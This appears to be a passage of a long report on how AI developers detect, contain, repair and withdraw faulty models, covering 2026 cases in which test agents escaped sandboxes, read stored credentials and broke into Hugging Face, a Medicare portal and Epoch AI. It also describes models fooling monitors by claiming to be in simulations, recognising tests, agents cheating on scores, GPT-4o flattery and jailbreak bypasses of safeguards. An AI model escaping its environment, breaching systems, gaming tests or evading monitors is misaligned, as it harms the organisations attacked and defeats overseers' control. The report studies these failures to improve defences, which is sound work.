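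The agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys and credentials, in OpenAI's own systems during the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops. OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by 20 July. It reported the models involved shut down by 23 July, but it found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI had also come close to identifying the problem two weeks earlier. An internal software service that the agents were misusing failed on 4 July, and the next day staff noticed unusual activity on it and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt service running in about five and a half hours. Agents reached the internet through it again 47 hours later, and broke into Hugging Face three days after that. If detection is dated to 5 July, OpenAI noticed the problem six days before the breach and responded within hours, but its interim measure did not stop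 the agents.

Its chronology includes even earlier signs. Agents first wrote an unexpected file to the internal service on 20 April, and first wrote a file to an outside platform on 26 May, 54 days before the July alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Documents that reached parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI had logged the access by 12 August and that officials saw the email on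 11 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

The government learned of the OpenAI agent's access to the Medicare web portal exactly 12 weeks after it happened. The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said that the model obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. No containment date is public. The government had to do part of the repair, because the portal was an old system and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

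Anthropic searched its tests for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and, after seeing signs of internet access, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of the three when it published its account on 30 July. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

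The search had missed a fourth case, a breach from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August in another set of runs with internet access, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

All four breaches happened in tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had left internet access open. If Anthropic had noticed the first one in January and checked the partner's other tests, it would probably have prevented the other three. Unlike the software company in the invented case, Anthropic did not know that a first incident had happened.

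Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests with new controls by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A classifier now blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is closed, and to state in the prompt what is out of bounds. The company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most were running again by 31 August, but some were still waiting for staff to review them by hand and others for an updated classifier.

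These steps contain the problem but don't remove it from the models. In Anthropic's simulation of one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the original, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single root cause and warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. Containment took under a day, but there is no date for the final fix.

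In the latest case, researchers were testing another company's model. On 20 October, about 40 agents run by the research company Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which maintains a mathematics benchmark. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report published on 16 November, Epoch itself noticed the activity. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one, so the first containment measure failed here too. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm.

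### Detection took longer than containment

In all four rows of the table that give both the time to detection and the time to containment, detection took longer. The gap is widest in Anthropic's tests. The earliest of the three breaches it found in July went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, but the tests stopped within a day of the first suspicion. Stopping them in an hour instead of a day would have saved less than a day, while halving the time to detection would have saved at least six weeks.

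Two cases do not fit this pattern, because the delay came after the problem could be seen. The Grok images were visible from the start. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but the run continued for about two hours because an automatic stop failed.

Only two rows have a figure for the final fix, and in both the developer could restore an older version or remove a piece of code. For the tests, no developer has published a date by which it expects the underlying behaviour to be gone. The record supports the claim that detection takes longer than containment, but there is too little data to tell whether detection also takes longer than a complete repair.

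Problems in products probably come to light sooner than problems in test runs, because millions of people see what the products do and some of them complain. Nobody outside the company sees a test run, and staff had often not read the transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic did not begin looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in its reply suggests its own systems would have caught the breaches. OpenAI similarly found the Medicare access during a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack. That attack led to the discovery of at least five earlier incidents: the Medicare access and Anthropic's four. In an industry with few incidents on record, this is a strong practical argument for publishing them early.

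Both companies have since concentrated on noticing problems sooner. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In Anthropic's tests of its new monitors, those that act during a run reliably caught the behaviour, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

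### How far the public record can be trusted

The published cases are a small selection. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be minor, since Fladgate's summary of that report describes behaviour ranging from bypassed guardrails to unauthorised communication between agents. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents, about a third of the more than 80 it had disclosed to investigators. No court has tested the allegation, and the cases were not necessarily all successful attacks.

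Companies have also decided what outsiders could examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the Hugging Face attack, but only the events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excludes the warning signs of May and June, the failed repair of 5 and 6 July, and the whole response from 19 July. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for the time to detection and the time to containment, the two intervals that matter most to a regulator. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, is broader because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

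The dates developers gave have held up better than their explanations. Hugging Face's reconstruction places the agents' activity between 9 and 13 July, which matches OpenAI's chronology, and the Australian documents support the dates OpenAI had admitted for Medicare. But Anthropic changed its explanation within weeks. In July it wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. After a closer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its earlier claims had been too strong. It attributed the mistake partly to its wish to publish quickly.

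OpenAI, by contrast, waited before disclosing the Medicare breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The two experiences are compatible, because a first notice can safely contain what happened, when and to whom, and the explanation can follow once somebody has checked it. Kwon's admission also means that the people affected can't be relied on to discover a breach if the company stays silent.

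Even if every company reported honestly, the record would still be missing recent incidents that are hard to detect, because an incident enters it only once somebody has found it. Suppose a developer has one breach a month, and notices half of them within a week and the other half after seven months. An analyst who looked in December at the breaches since June would see only the quick ones and conclude that detection takes a week, when the true average is nearly four months. Anthropic's January breach would have been missing from any count made before August. The detection times in the table therefore probably understate how long developers will take to find incidents that are still undetected.

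## How quickly an AI component can be repaired, and how a repair is proved

After a developer notices a fault, the repair time depends on which component the developer changes. Staff can remove a tool from an agent within an hour, while retraining a large model from scratch takes months. Quick repairs mostly stop the fault from doing harm but leave it in the model. Slower repairs change the model itself, which makes it harder to tell whether the fault is gone and what else has changed. The table lists the options roughly from fastest to slowest.

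| Repair | Time in a documented case | What it leaves unrepaired | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut access or remove a tool | About an hour | The model's behaviour | Tasks that need the tool |
| Correct the code around the model | One to four days | The model's behaviour | Normal functions of the software |
| Change the system prompt | Under a day | The effects of training | Answers to unrelated requests |
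| Return to an earlier version | About 24 hours | Faults that the earlier version shares | Improvements made since |
| Add or retrain a classifier | Up to 18 days | The model's behaviour, and attacks the classifier misses | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Further training | 60 hours, in an experiment | Behaviour in situations unlike the training examples | General ability |
| Full retraining | No documented case; probably months | Faults whose cause is still in the data | Anything, because the result is a new model |

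### Cutting access and correcting the surrounding code

The invented software company took one afternoon to remove the merging agent's permission to delete records. A real case was similarly quick. On 28 July 2026, monitoring at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected unusual data transfers during tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. However, an agent that can no longer delete records may still overwrite them if it has permission to edit, so engineers need to look for other routes to the same harm.

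Repairs to ordinary program code tend to take days. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that combined conventional software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. In June 2026, the company took four days to fix another flaw, which let attackers run an invisible agent and send it commands by email, according to SecurityWeek.

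*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that quick patches can be incomplete in software that passes a model's output to other programs. Among coding agents' unsuccessful patches, 27% to 44% kept the software working but left it open to attack, and another 11% to 25% stopped the attack but broke normal functions. One agent blocked dangerous database commands by searching for certain words, so the software also rejected harmless queries that contained the word "attach". The paper recommends enforcing limits where the command runs. For the merging agent, this would mean a database that blocks any deletion of more than, say, 50 records, whatever command the model issues.

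### The GPT-4o rollback

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI changed the system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model. Changing the prompt was quick because it didn't require changing the weights. Restoring the previous version took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

The prompt could reduce the flattery but not remove its cause, which was in the training. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including new ways of using feedback from users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

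An experiment on a much smaller model suggests that a prompt can be far less effective than training. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) tried to stop the model from giving in when a user wrongly rejected a correct answer. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the model still gave in during 35% of test conversations of a new kind, compared with 5.3% after further training.

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it removed the whole update, including any parts that worked. The version it restored was fairly recent, because the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. A rollback is quick only if the previous version is still available and does not have the fault. It cannot fix a fault that has been in every version.

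OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release:

- Fixed test sets covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none measured flattery.
- Safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers tried the model by hand, but those with doubts spoke of its tone and style and did not name flattery.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

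The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and how much people used the model. Training had rewarded the same ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on the test. A larger trial with the same measures would have given the same result. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even if the other results looked good.

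### Classifiers built from a few examples

After seeing an attack on its model, a developer can train a classifier to recognise similar requests without changing the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a handful of examples can provide. It used six published jailbreaking methods, such as writing a request in cipher or leading up to it over several messages, against three models, including GPT-4o. A classifier checked each incoming request.

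For each attack method, the researchers gave the defence one or a few successful attacks and had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, both with the same method and with a variant the defence had not seen, such as Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher.

Retraining the classifier on the imitations was the best of the five defences. With one example of each attack method, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the same methods and more than 15-fold for the unseen variants. Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained classifier succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000. Automatically written text-matching rules also worked well against the same methods but lost more of their effect against variants. Retraining the classifier slightly increased refusals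 of harmless requests.

A 15-fold reduction may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. An attack that worked 30% of the time before the repair and 2% afterwards would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Peng and colleagues also chose their variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design around it. They consider the approach best suited to failures that each do little harm, since a developer must see an attack before responding to it. It may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great damage.

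The experiment shows what a finished classifier can do, but developers also have to build and test one for a real product. Anthropic did this within 18 days in June 2026, before Claude Fable 5 returned to service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Correcting such side effects can take longer than adding the safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months after Fable 5's launch, the company cut the number of biology questions its safeguards diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. In September, its safeguards for Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked 60% fewer requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of this reduction to a policy change that lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

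### Further training and full retraining

A developer can change the model's own behaviour by training it further on examples of the right response. Zhang and colleagues built an automated system that does this from a single example of a failure. A language-model agent works out what might have caused the failure and writes many similar requests, each paired with a harmless counterpart so that training does not make the model too cautious. It then adjusts the mixture of training examples over many attempts.

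The repair was much less successful on other researchers' tests. The 5.3% failure rate came from conversations that the system itself had generated. On an outside benchmark for flattery, the rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The repair hardly changed the model's general ability, but when the researchers reused the same settings on a second model, its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, fell from 46% to 12%. The automated system avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary material, but it then reduced the flattery only slightly.

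A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), measured how quickly AI agents could find such repairs. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of failure in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score from a separate program.

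Each repair was scored by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Repairs that clearly reduced general ability were rejected. According to Anthropic, the best repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases the leading method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' methods did better than proposals from 28 safety researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

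The researchers also tried a larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

A developer with good tests might therefore have a candidate repair within three days. But the agents needed several benchmarks for each failure, because improvements made against only one did not carry over to other tests. After a first incident, a developer may have a single example and no benchmark. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call new and rare failures an open problem. They also did not test whether the repairs survive later training on other tasks.

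A repair can also look sound when it is not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research may produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The risk is greatest for tasks that people find hard to check. A benchmark reduces the risk for the failure it measures, so writing the tests may take a developer longer than finding the repair.

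Full retraining is the remaining option if the cause lies in data that the model learned from early on. It takes by far the longest and produces a new model with its own faults, so the developer must repeat every safety test, and the old model's service record counts for little. For models that lose ability easily, Zhang and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative, including the safety examples in the general training that follows the first and longest stage.

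### Narrow repairs and similar cases

Further training can hide a fault from standard tests without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary, helpful answers, as a developer might to correct the problem. Harmful answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. But when they told the model to format its answers like code, as in the bad examples, 0.41% of the answers were harmful, compared with none from a model that had never seen those examples.

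The triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, a fifth of the recipes in the training data were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The trained model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. After an incident, engineers should test the model on ordinary requests and on requests that resemble the incident and the data that may have caused it.

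A repair can also go too far and block harmless requests. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studied activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The study collected 400 jailbreak failures from eight open-weight models and tested four steering methods on four of those models. For each failure, another language model wrote 19 variants of the harmful request, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the harmful one and five with the same key words.

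Most of the repairs worked on the harmful variants, but many also affected the harmless requests. One method raised a Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 31% to 82%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 97% to 71%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, dropped by only 0.07 percentage points, so a developer that checked only general ability would have missed the damage. Another method achieved the best balance in a small Qwen model, which refused 93% of harmful requests and answered 94% of harmless ones, but its MMLU score fell by almost five points.

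The four models are small, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. Canesse and colleagues tested each repair separately and say the combined effects of many repairs still need study. A developer that patches a model after every incident could accumulate small losses that no single test reveals.

### How many clean tests a repair needs

Suppose engineers want to show that a repaired component fails less often than some rate p. If it failed at exactly that rate, the chance that n independent tests would all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the engineers need enough clean tests to make this chance 5% or less:

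(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is below a small value p, engineers need about 3/p tests without a failure, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. A rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests, and a rate below 1 in a million takes almost 3 million. If each test lasts a minute, 100 machines can finish the first set in half an hour but need three weeks for the second. If one test fails, the engineers need about 4.7/p tests in total to make the same claim.

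Engineers need far fewer tests to prove a repair when they know what triggers the fault. If the merging agent deletes records in 2% of its attempts at tables with two address columns, and one merge in 200 involves such a table, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. After 3,000 clean runs on these tables, engineers can claim that the fault now occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, and so in fewer than 1 in 200,000 merges overall. Testing randomly selected merges would take 600,000 clean runs to support the same claim. However, the targeted tests cover only the known trigger, and other kinds of table might still cause deletions.

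The 3/p rule holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better. If a model recognised 90% of 3,000 tests and behaved well in all of those regardless of its usual failure rate, only the other 300 tests would count, and a clean result would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognised every test, a clean result would not be evidence of how it behaves in use.

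Engineers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, so they cannot correct the calculation. When Chen and colleagues worked on larger models, they rejected repairs that made the model more likely to recognise a test. One of their goals for future research is to develop realistic tests that a model cannot easily recognise.

Repeated attempts also weaken the proof. A component that still fails once in 1,000 uses has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. If engineers try 20 useless repairs and run the same 3,000 tests on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A developer can guard against this by reserving one set of tests for the final candidate.

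The rule does not cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. A developer has to search for those inputs as an attacker would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated search, trained by reinforcement learning, for ways to hijack its browsing agent, so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. A search that finds nothing is useful evidence, but it does not give a failure rate.

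### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on a standard set of conversations, where it did as well as an earlier model, and on a harder set of multi-turn conversations modelled on real use. The harder set is more informative, because a test that every version passes cannot show that one has become worse.

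After an incident, the regression tests should include the request that caused it, harmful variants of it, and harmless requests that look similar. They should also include earlier incidents, because fixing one failure can make another worse. For this reason, Chen and colleagues addressed all ten failures together when they trained the early version of Opus 4.8, and rejected any repair that significantly worsened one of them.

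In a staged release, the developer gives the repaired version to a small share of users first and watches for problems. This works best for obvious faults, such as the crash that CrowdStrike's update caused. How much a stage can reveal also depends on the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so a trial on 1% of them would have reached five million people. But a trial of that size would still have missed the flattery if OpenAI had judged the update by users' approval. The company now plans an extra stage for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback before release.

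The software company has far less usage data to learn from. Its 400 firms run about 480 merges a day, so a one-day trial at four firms would cover about five. It would have a 95% chance of exposing a new fault only if the fault affected at least 45% of merges. Much rarer faults would almost certainly reach the other firms.

The company could instead run the retrained model at all 400 firms with the deletion permission still switched off, and log which records it would have deleted. This tests the model on real work at little risk, with no artificial test for it to recognise. But the old version failed only once in 10,000 merges, so the company would need 30,000 merges without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the new one fails less often. That would take nine weeks at the present pace, compared with hours for the 3,000 runs on tables with two address columns.

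## Taking a model out of use and putting it back

While engineers fix and test a faulty model, someone has to decide whether people may keep using it. In June 2026 a US government order in effect made that decision for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that had been public for three days. Anthropic switched it off for every user and brought it back 19 days later. The company said nobody had shown it a way round the model's safeguards that had led to harm, so the model was withdrawn over a demonstrated weakness rather than a known serious incident. Critics and defenders of the order disagreed about whether the evidence was good and whether everyone had to lose access, but they paid less attention to what Anthropic should have had to prove before the model returned.

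### Claude Fable 5 from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the request to fix the problem seriously. But a source close to Anthropic says that the first call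 contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately and used export-control law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a short request. The requests began to fail at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

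Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 without an export licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier to block the reported method.

### Whether the evidence was good

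The government published little of its reasoning. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. He also relied on a rule about a defined set of countries, although the order covered foreign nationals from anywhere.

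Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a representative asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

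Fox Business reported a much more serious claim, which it linked to administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far better than Claude Opus 4.8, its previous general model, at writing code that exploits vulnerabilities. Epoch AI gathered about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the slightly older Mythos Preview was already a major advance in this skill.

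Anthropic denies that the reported method opened anything of the kind. It repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models and says that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. The company says the method gave access only to routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a precaution.

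Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a good test, because a bypass matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, had a commercial interest in the result, and used the examples in one report. The comparison may not show what the same bypass method could do on harder tasks, where Fable 5's advantage is larger. Anthropic is also the source of the claim that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which would count against the officials' version.

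More testing could have settled much of this dispute. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort it takes to use;
- how easily other people can find it.

The June bypass would score low on the first two criteria as Anthropic describes it, but high on both as Fox Business reported it. CAISI could have tried the reported method on difficult hacking tasks and compared the results with those of weaker models and of Mythos 5. The public evidence for a narrow weakness is good, but for a broad one it depends on unnamed officials.

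### Whether everyone had to lose access

The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks officials used export controls because they wanted to stop everyone from using the model (Scientific American, *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, calls the restriction a "very blunt instrument".

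Whether full withdrawal was proportionate depends on which account of the evidence is right. If the bypass gave the public the abilities that Anthropic reserved for approved partners, the classifiers had failed at their main purpose, and cutting off the public was the only quick way to contain the risk. If it let only borderline requests through, blocking more requests of that kind would have been enough. Anthropic had already done this for biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because, it said, refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A temporary block on more security and debugging requests would have annoyed programmers but left the model available for everything else.

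Nobody could be sure on the first evening which account was right, and the possible harm was large. This is a reasonable argument for suspending the model for a few days of testing, but a much weaker one for suspending it for 19 days. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, as a general standard, halt every new release in the industry, since no developer can prevent all such bypasses. That is a good objection to a lasting ban, but a short suspension for testing would not have that effect.

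The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was even weaker. Its users were approved partners who already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so the bypass gave them nothing new. The government's worry about foreign military intelligence could still apply to some partners, but a list of approved organisations, like the one the Commerce Department adopted two weeks later, would have dealt with that.

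### Degrees of withdrawal and the fallback for each

A developer that wants to withdraw a model for only some users or requests has to be able to distinguish them from the rest. It also needs an alternative for the people who lose access.

| What the developer withdraws | What it must be able to identify | Fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature or type of request | Risky requests | A weaker model answers them | Fable 5 passes blocked requests to another Claude model |
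| A group of users | Who each user is | Approved users keep access and others get an older model | Mythos 5 returned first to listed organisations |
| A region | Where each user is | An older model or another supplier | The June order was wider, since it also covered foreigners in the United States |
| The whole model | Every place where it runs | An older model, or staff doing the work by hand | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June |

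In June, Anthropic could not limit the withdrawal to one group because it had not collected the information it needed. Knowing which customers were American companies would not have been enough, since the order also covered their foreign employees. A developer can prepare for more plausible restrictions, such as keeping service for hospitals or verified security teams, by checking those customers' identities in advance. Withdrawing a model from one region is technically easier but has political drawbacks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

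The fallback also has to work without human help. When Fable 5 stopped responding, Willison's script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8 instead. A person can follow that advice, but an automated program will fail unless its developers have written the switch into its code. Anthropic advises business customers to set up a fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. The software company in the invented case would also need a fallback for a full withdrawal, or its agent would stop at all 400 firms on a Friday night. The company should also test the agent on the second model beforehand, because that model might mishandle tables with two address columns too.

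Switching to a weaker model suits a case like Fable 5, where the concern was that the model was too capable. It is less suitable if customers need the stronger model's accuracy, for example to check drug interactions. Those customers may be safer with a qualified person doing the work more slowly.

### Harm to people and firms that depend on the model

Computer-security specialists protested most about the June order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it. The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, argued that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research. Swire adds that banks and other critical services in allied countries also need the best tools, since attackers can reach American systems through a weaker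 foreign partner.

The protesters had evidence that these models help defenders. Mozilla said its engineers had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which they fixed in one version of Firefox. But the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. Partners who could still use the older model therefore probably lost less than the protesters suggested. Most Fable 5 customers had also had only three days to build on it. Withdrawing a model after a year of heavy use would do much more damage, even for the same fault.

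Some harm continues after a withdrawal because people and records have already changed. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves, procedures may still follow the system's categories, and its wrong outputs may remain on file as facts. Frimpong's best-documented example is a Dutch tax authority algorithm that flagged childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud between 2013 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, when the system was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The evidence for his other example, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is weaker, and he acknowledges that no independent account shows whether the tool had any lasting effect on how Amazon's recruiters worked.

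Frimpong proposes that organisations keep a record of the decisions a withdrawn system influenced, review those decisions, let affected people contest them and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. In the invented case, switching off the agent would not restore the 9,000 deleted records. The software company would also need to search for wrong merges at the other firms, since these may look like ordinary data.

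### Copies on other companies' computers

Anthropic also sells Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 1 July it restored the model on its own services and promised to do the same on the three clouds as quickly as possible. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the model returned there soon after. A few days' delay in restoring the model did little harm, but the same delay in a withdrawal would leave a dangerous model running. Developers should therefore agree with each cloud company in advance who can switch a model off, how fast, and who confirms that it has stopped. Each cloud also needs the repaired safeguards before it restores the model, or customers could avoid them by switching clouds.

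Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer that wants to be able to withdraw a new model could first offer it only as a hosted service, then release the weights after some months of use without a serious problem. This would catch faults that show up early in ordinary use, but it would do much less against people who intend to remove the safeguards, since they would wait for the download.

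The order of 12 June had a related limit, because withdrawing one model reduces the danger only to the extent that other available models cannot do the same thing. If Anthropic's comparison is right, anyone who wanted the results in Amazon's report could have obtained them from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 throughout the suspension.

### Whether a shutdown works when someone orders it

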